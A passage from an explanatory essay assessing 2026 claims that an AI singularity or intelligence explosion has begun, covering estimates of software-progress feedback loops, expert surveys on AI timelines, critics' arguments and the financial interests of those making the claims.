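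With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. If this pattern never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real constraints make that impossible.

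The result depends heavily on r, and for two of the three areas the 90 percent interval includes values below 1. One of those intervals extends down to about 0.73. At that value, with β unchanged, each doubling would take 21 percent longer than the last, nine doublings would take about eight years, and progress would slow to less than a fifth of its original pace. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so gains counted as software progress may have come partly from that growth.

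Chan and colleagues also estimate how large a workforce existing computers could support. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for

10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, so it describes a possible future workforce of researchers.

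According to the paper, gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems were probably approaching it. Altman's podcast remark was at most about two months old, and one of the paper's authors works for him. The paper and Altman could both be right only if he meant something other than an intelligence explosion in this sense. A software explosion could also happen while computing power stayed flat, and it would then not be a singularity under the computing-power definition. It would greatly change who does AI research, but whether it met the distributed-cognition definition would also depend on changes in other kinds of work.

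In a note to this paper, Chan and colleagues call it "tricky" to specify exactly what counts as an intelligence explosion and leave that to future work. They do suggest what to measure, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms improve.

### Claims since October

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman sets a stricter standard by asking for a system that sustains its own improvement without people, using only computing resources, power and access to data. He accepts that AI can improve parts of itself. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, has improved some of those used to train its own underlying model. But he compares this with efforts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to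 work together as a living cell.

The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that separate components will form a complete loop. But chemists have to assemble a cell from nothing, while AI companies already have a working research process and can replace the people in it one task at a time. Klainerman also doubts that training a machine towards a fixed objective could produce a new theory such as general relativity. This may be true, but research could still accelerate a great deal by improving existing ideas.

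By November, the claim was common enough for a magazine cover story. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with. In a companion piece, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil describes AI as a way for people to expand their thinking. This is close to the distributed-cognition definition, but he adds that the expansion will be exponential. He gives no test for when it becomes a singularity.

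Bauschard's (2026) criterion in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* is that AI produces new knowledge and people or machines use some of it to build better AI. His evidence includes an OpenAI proof about multiplying matrices, the basic operation in modern AI. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and the proof lowers the best known upper limit on that power from about 2.37 to 2.25. Independent mathematicians have written up and extended the argument, but Bauschard admits that nobody has checked several of his other examples.

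But the power describes how computation grows as matrices become extremely large, and lowering it might not necessarily make today's models cheaper to train. Bauschard's criterion is also too easy to meet. Crowcroft points out that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have long used software to write better software. To distinguish 2026 from earlier decades, the criterion would have to include how much of the improvement comes from AI and whether each round of improvement speeds up the next.

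### What surveys ask

Surveys include many more people, but their questions concern AI's abilities rather than the singularity. Vesti.bg cites one in which 2,778 specialists gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. The figures match a 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

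AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation. The date for a 50 percent chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks. This large effect of wording is a reason not to treat either date as a precise forecast. Both groups also answered before reasoning models began to appear in late 2024.

Neither question is about the two definitions. Someone who expects machines to match people with very little computing power can give the same date as someone who expects them to need enormous data centres. The survey questions also concern what machines could do, while the distributed-cognition definition depends on what people let them do. A hospital might keep its doctors after machines had become better at every medical task, and a company might hand most of its planning to machines that were still worse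 than its best managers.

The survey came closer to Good's idea when it asked about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A majority of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. Their answers concern a feedback loop that might happen later, so they are little evidence about whether one has started.

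Live Science also mentions a 2025 study of more than 8,000 predictions, some of which gave about a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a few decades. The study is large, but people who publish predictions are not a random sample of experts, and many have read each other's forecasts.

### Interests and private evidence

The people who say the singularity has begun often have money at stake. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Axios reports that investors have also put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded to build self-improving AI, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names three other companies working in the same area.

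But commercial interest doesn't predict what someone will say. Huang sells chips to companies pursuing self-improving AI, yet he calls the singularity made up. His business may also benefit if customers and governments stay calm. Pachocki and Clark signed a paper recommending more government oversight of their own employers, which makes their warning somewhat more credible. But warning about a product's power can also advertise it. The sceptics have smaller stakes of their own, such as Marcus's bet.

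Altman and Musk have also seen unreleased models and internal results that their critics have not, so we should give their statements some weight. Anthropic's statements deserve weight for the same reason, and Shivam quotes the company as saying that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that its models still choose goals much less well than people do. Because these insiders disagree, their access alone can't settle the question. OpenAI could make Altman's claim easier to judge by letting outside evaluators measure how much AI speeds up its research, as METR did at Anthropic.
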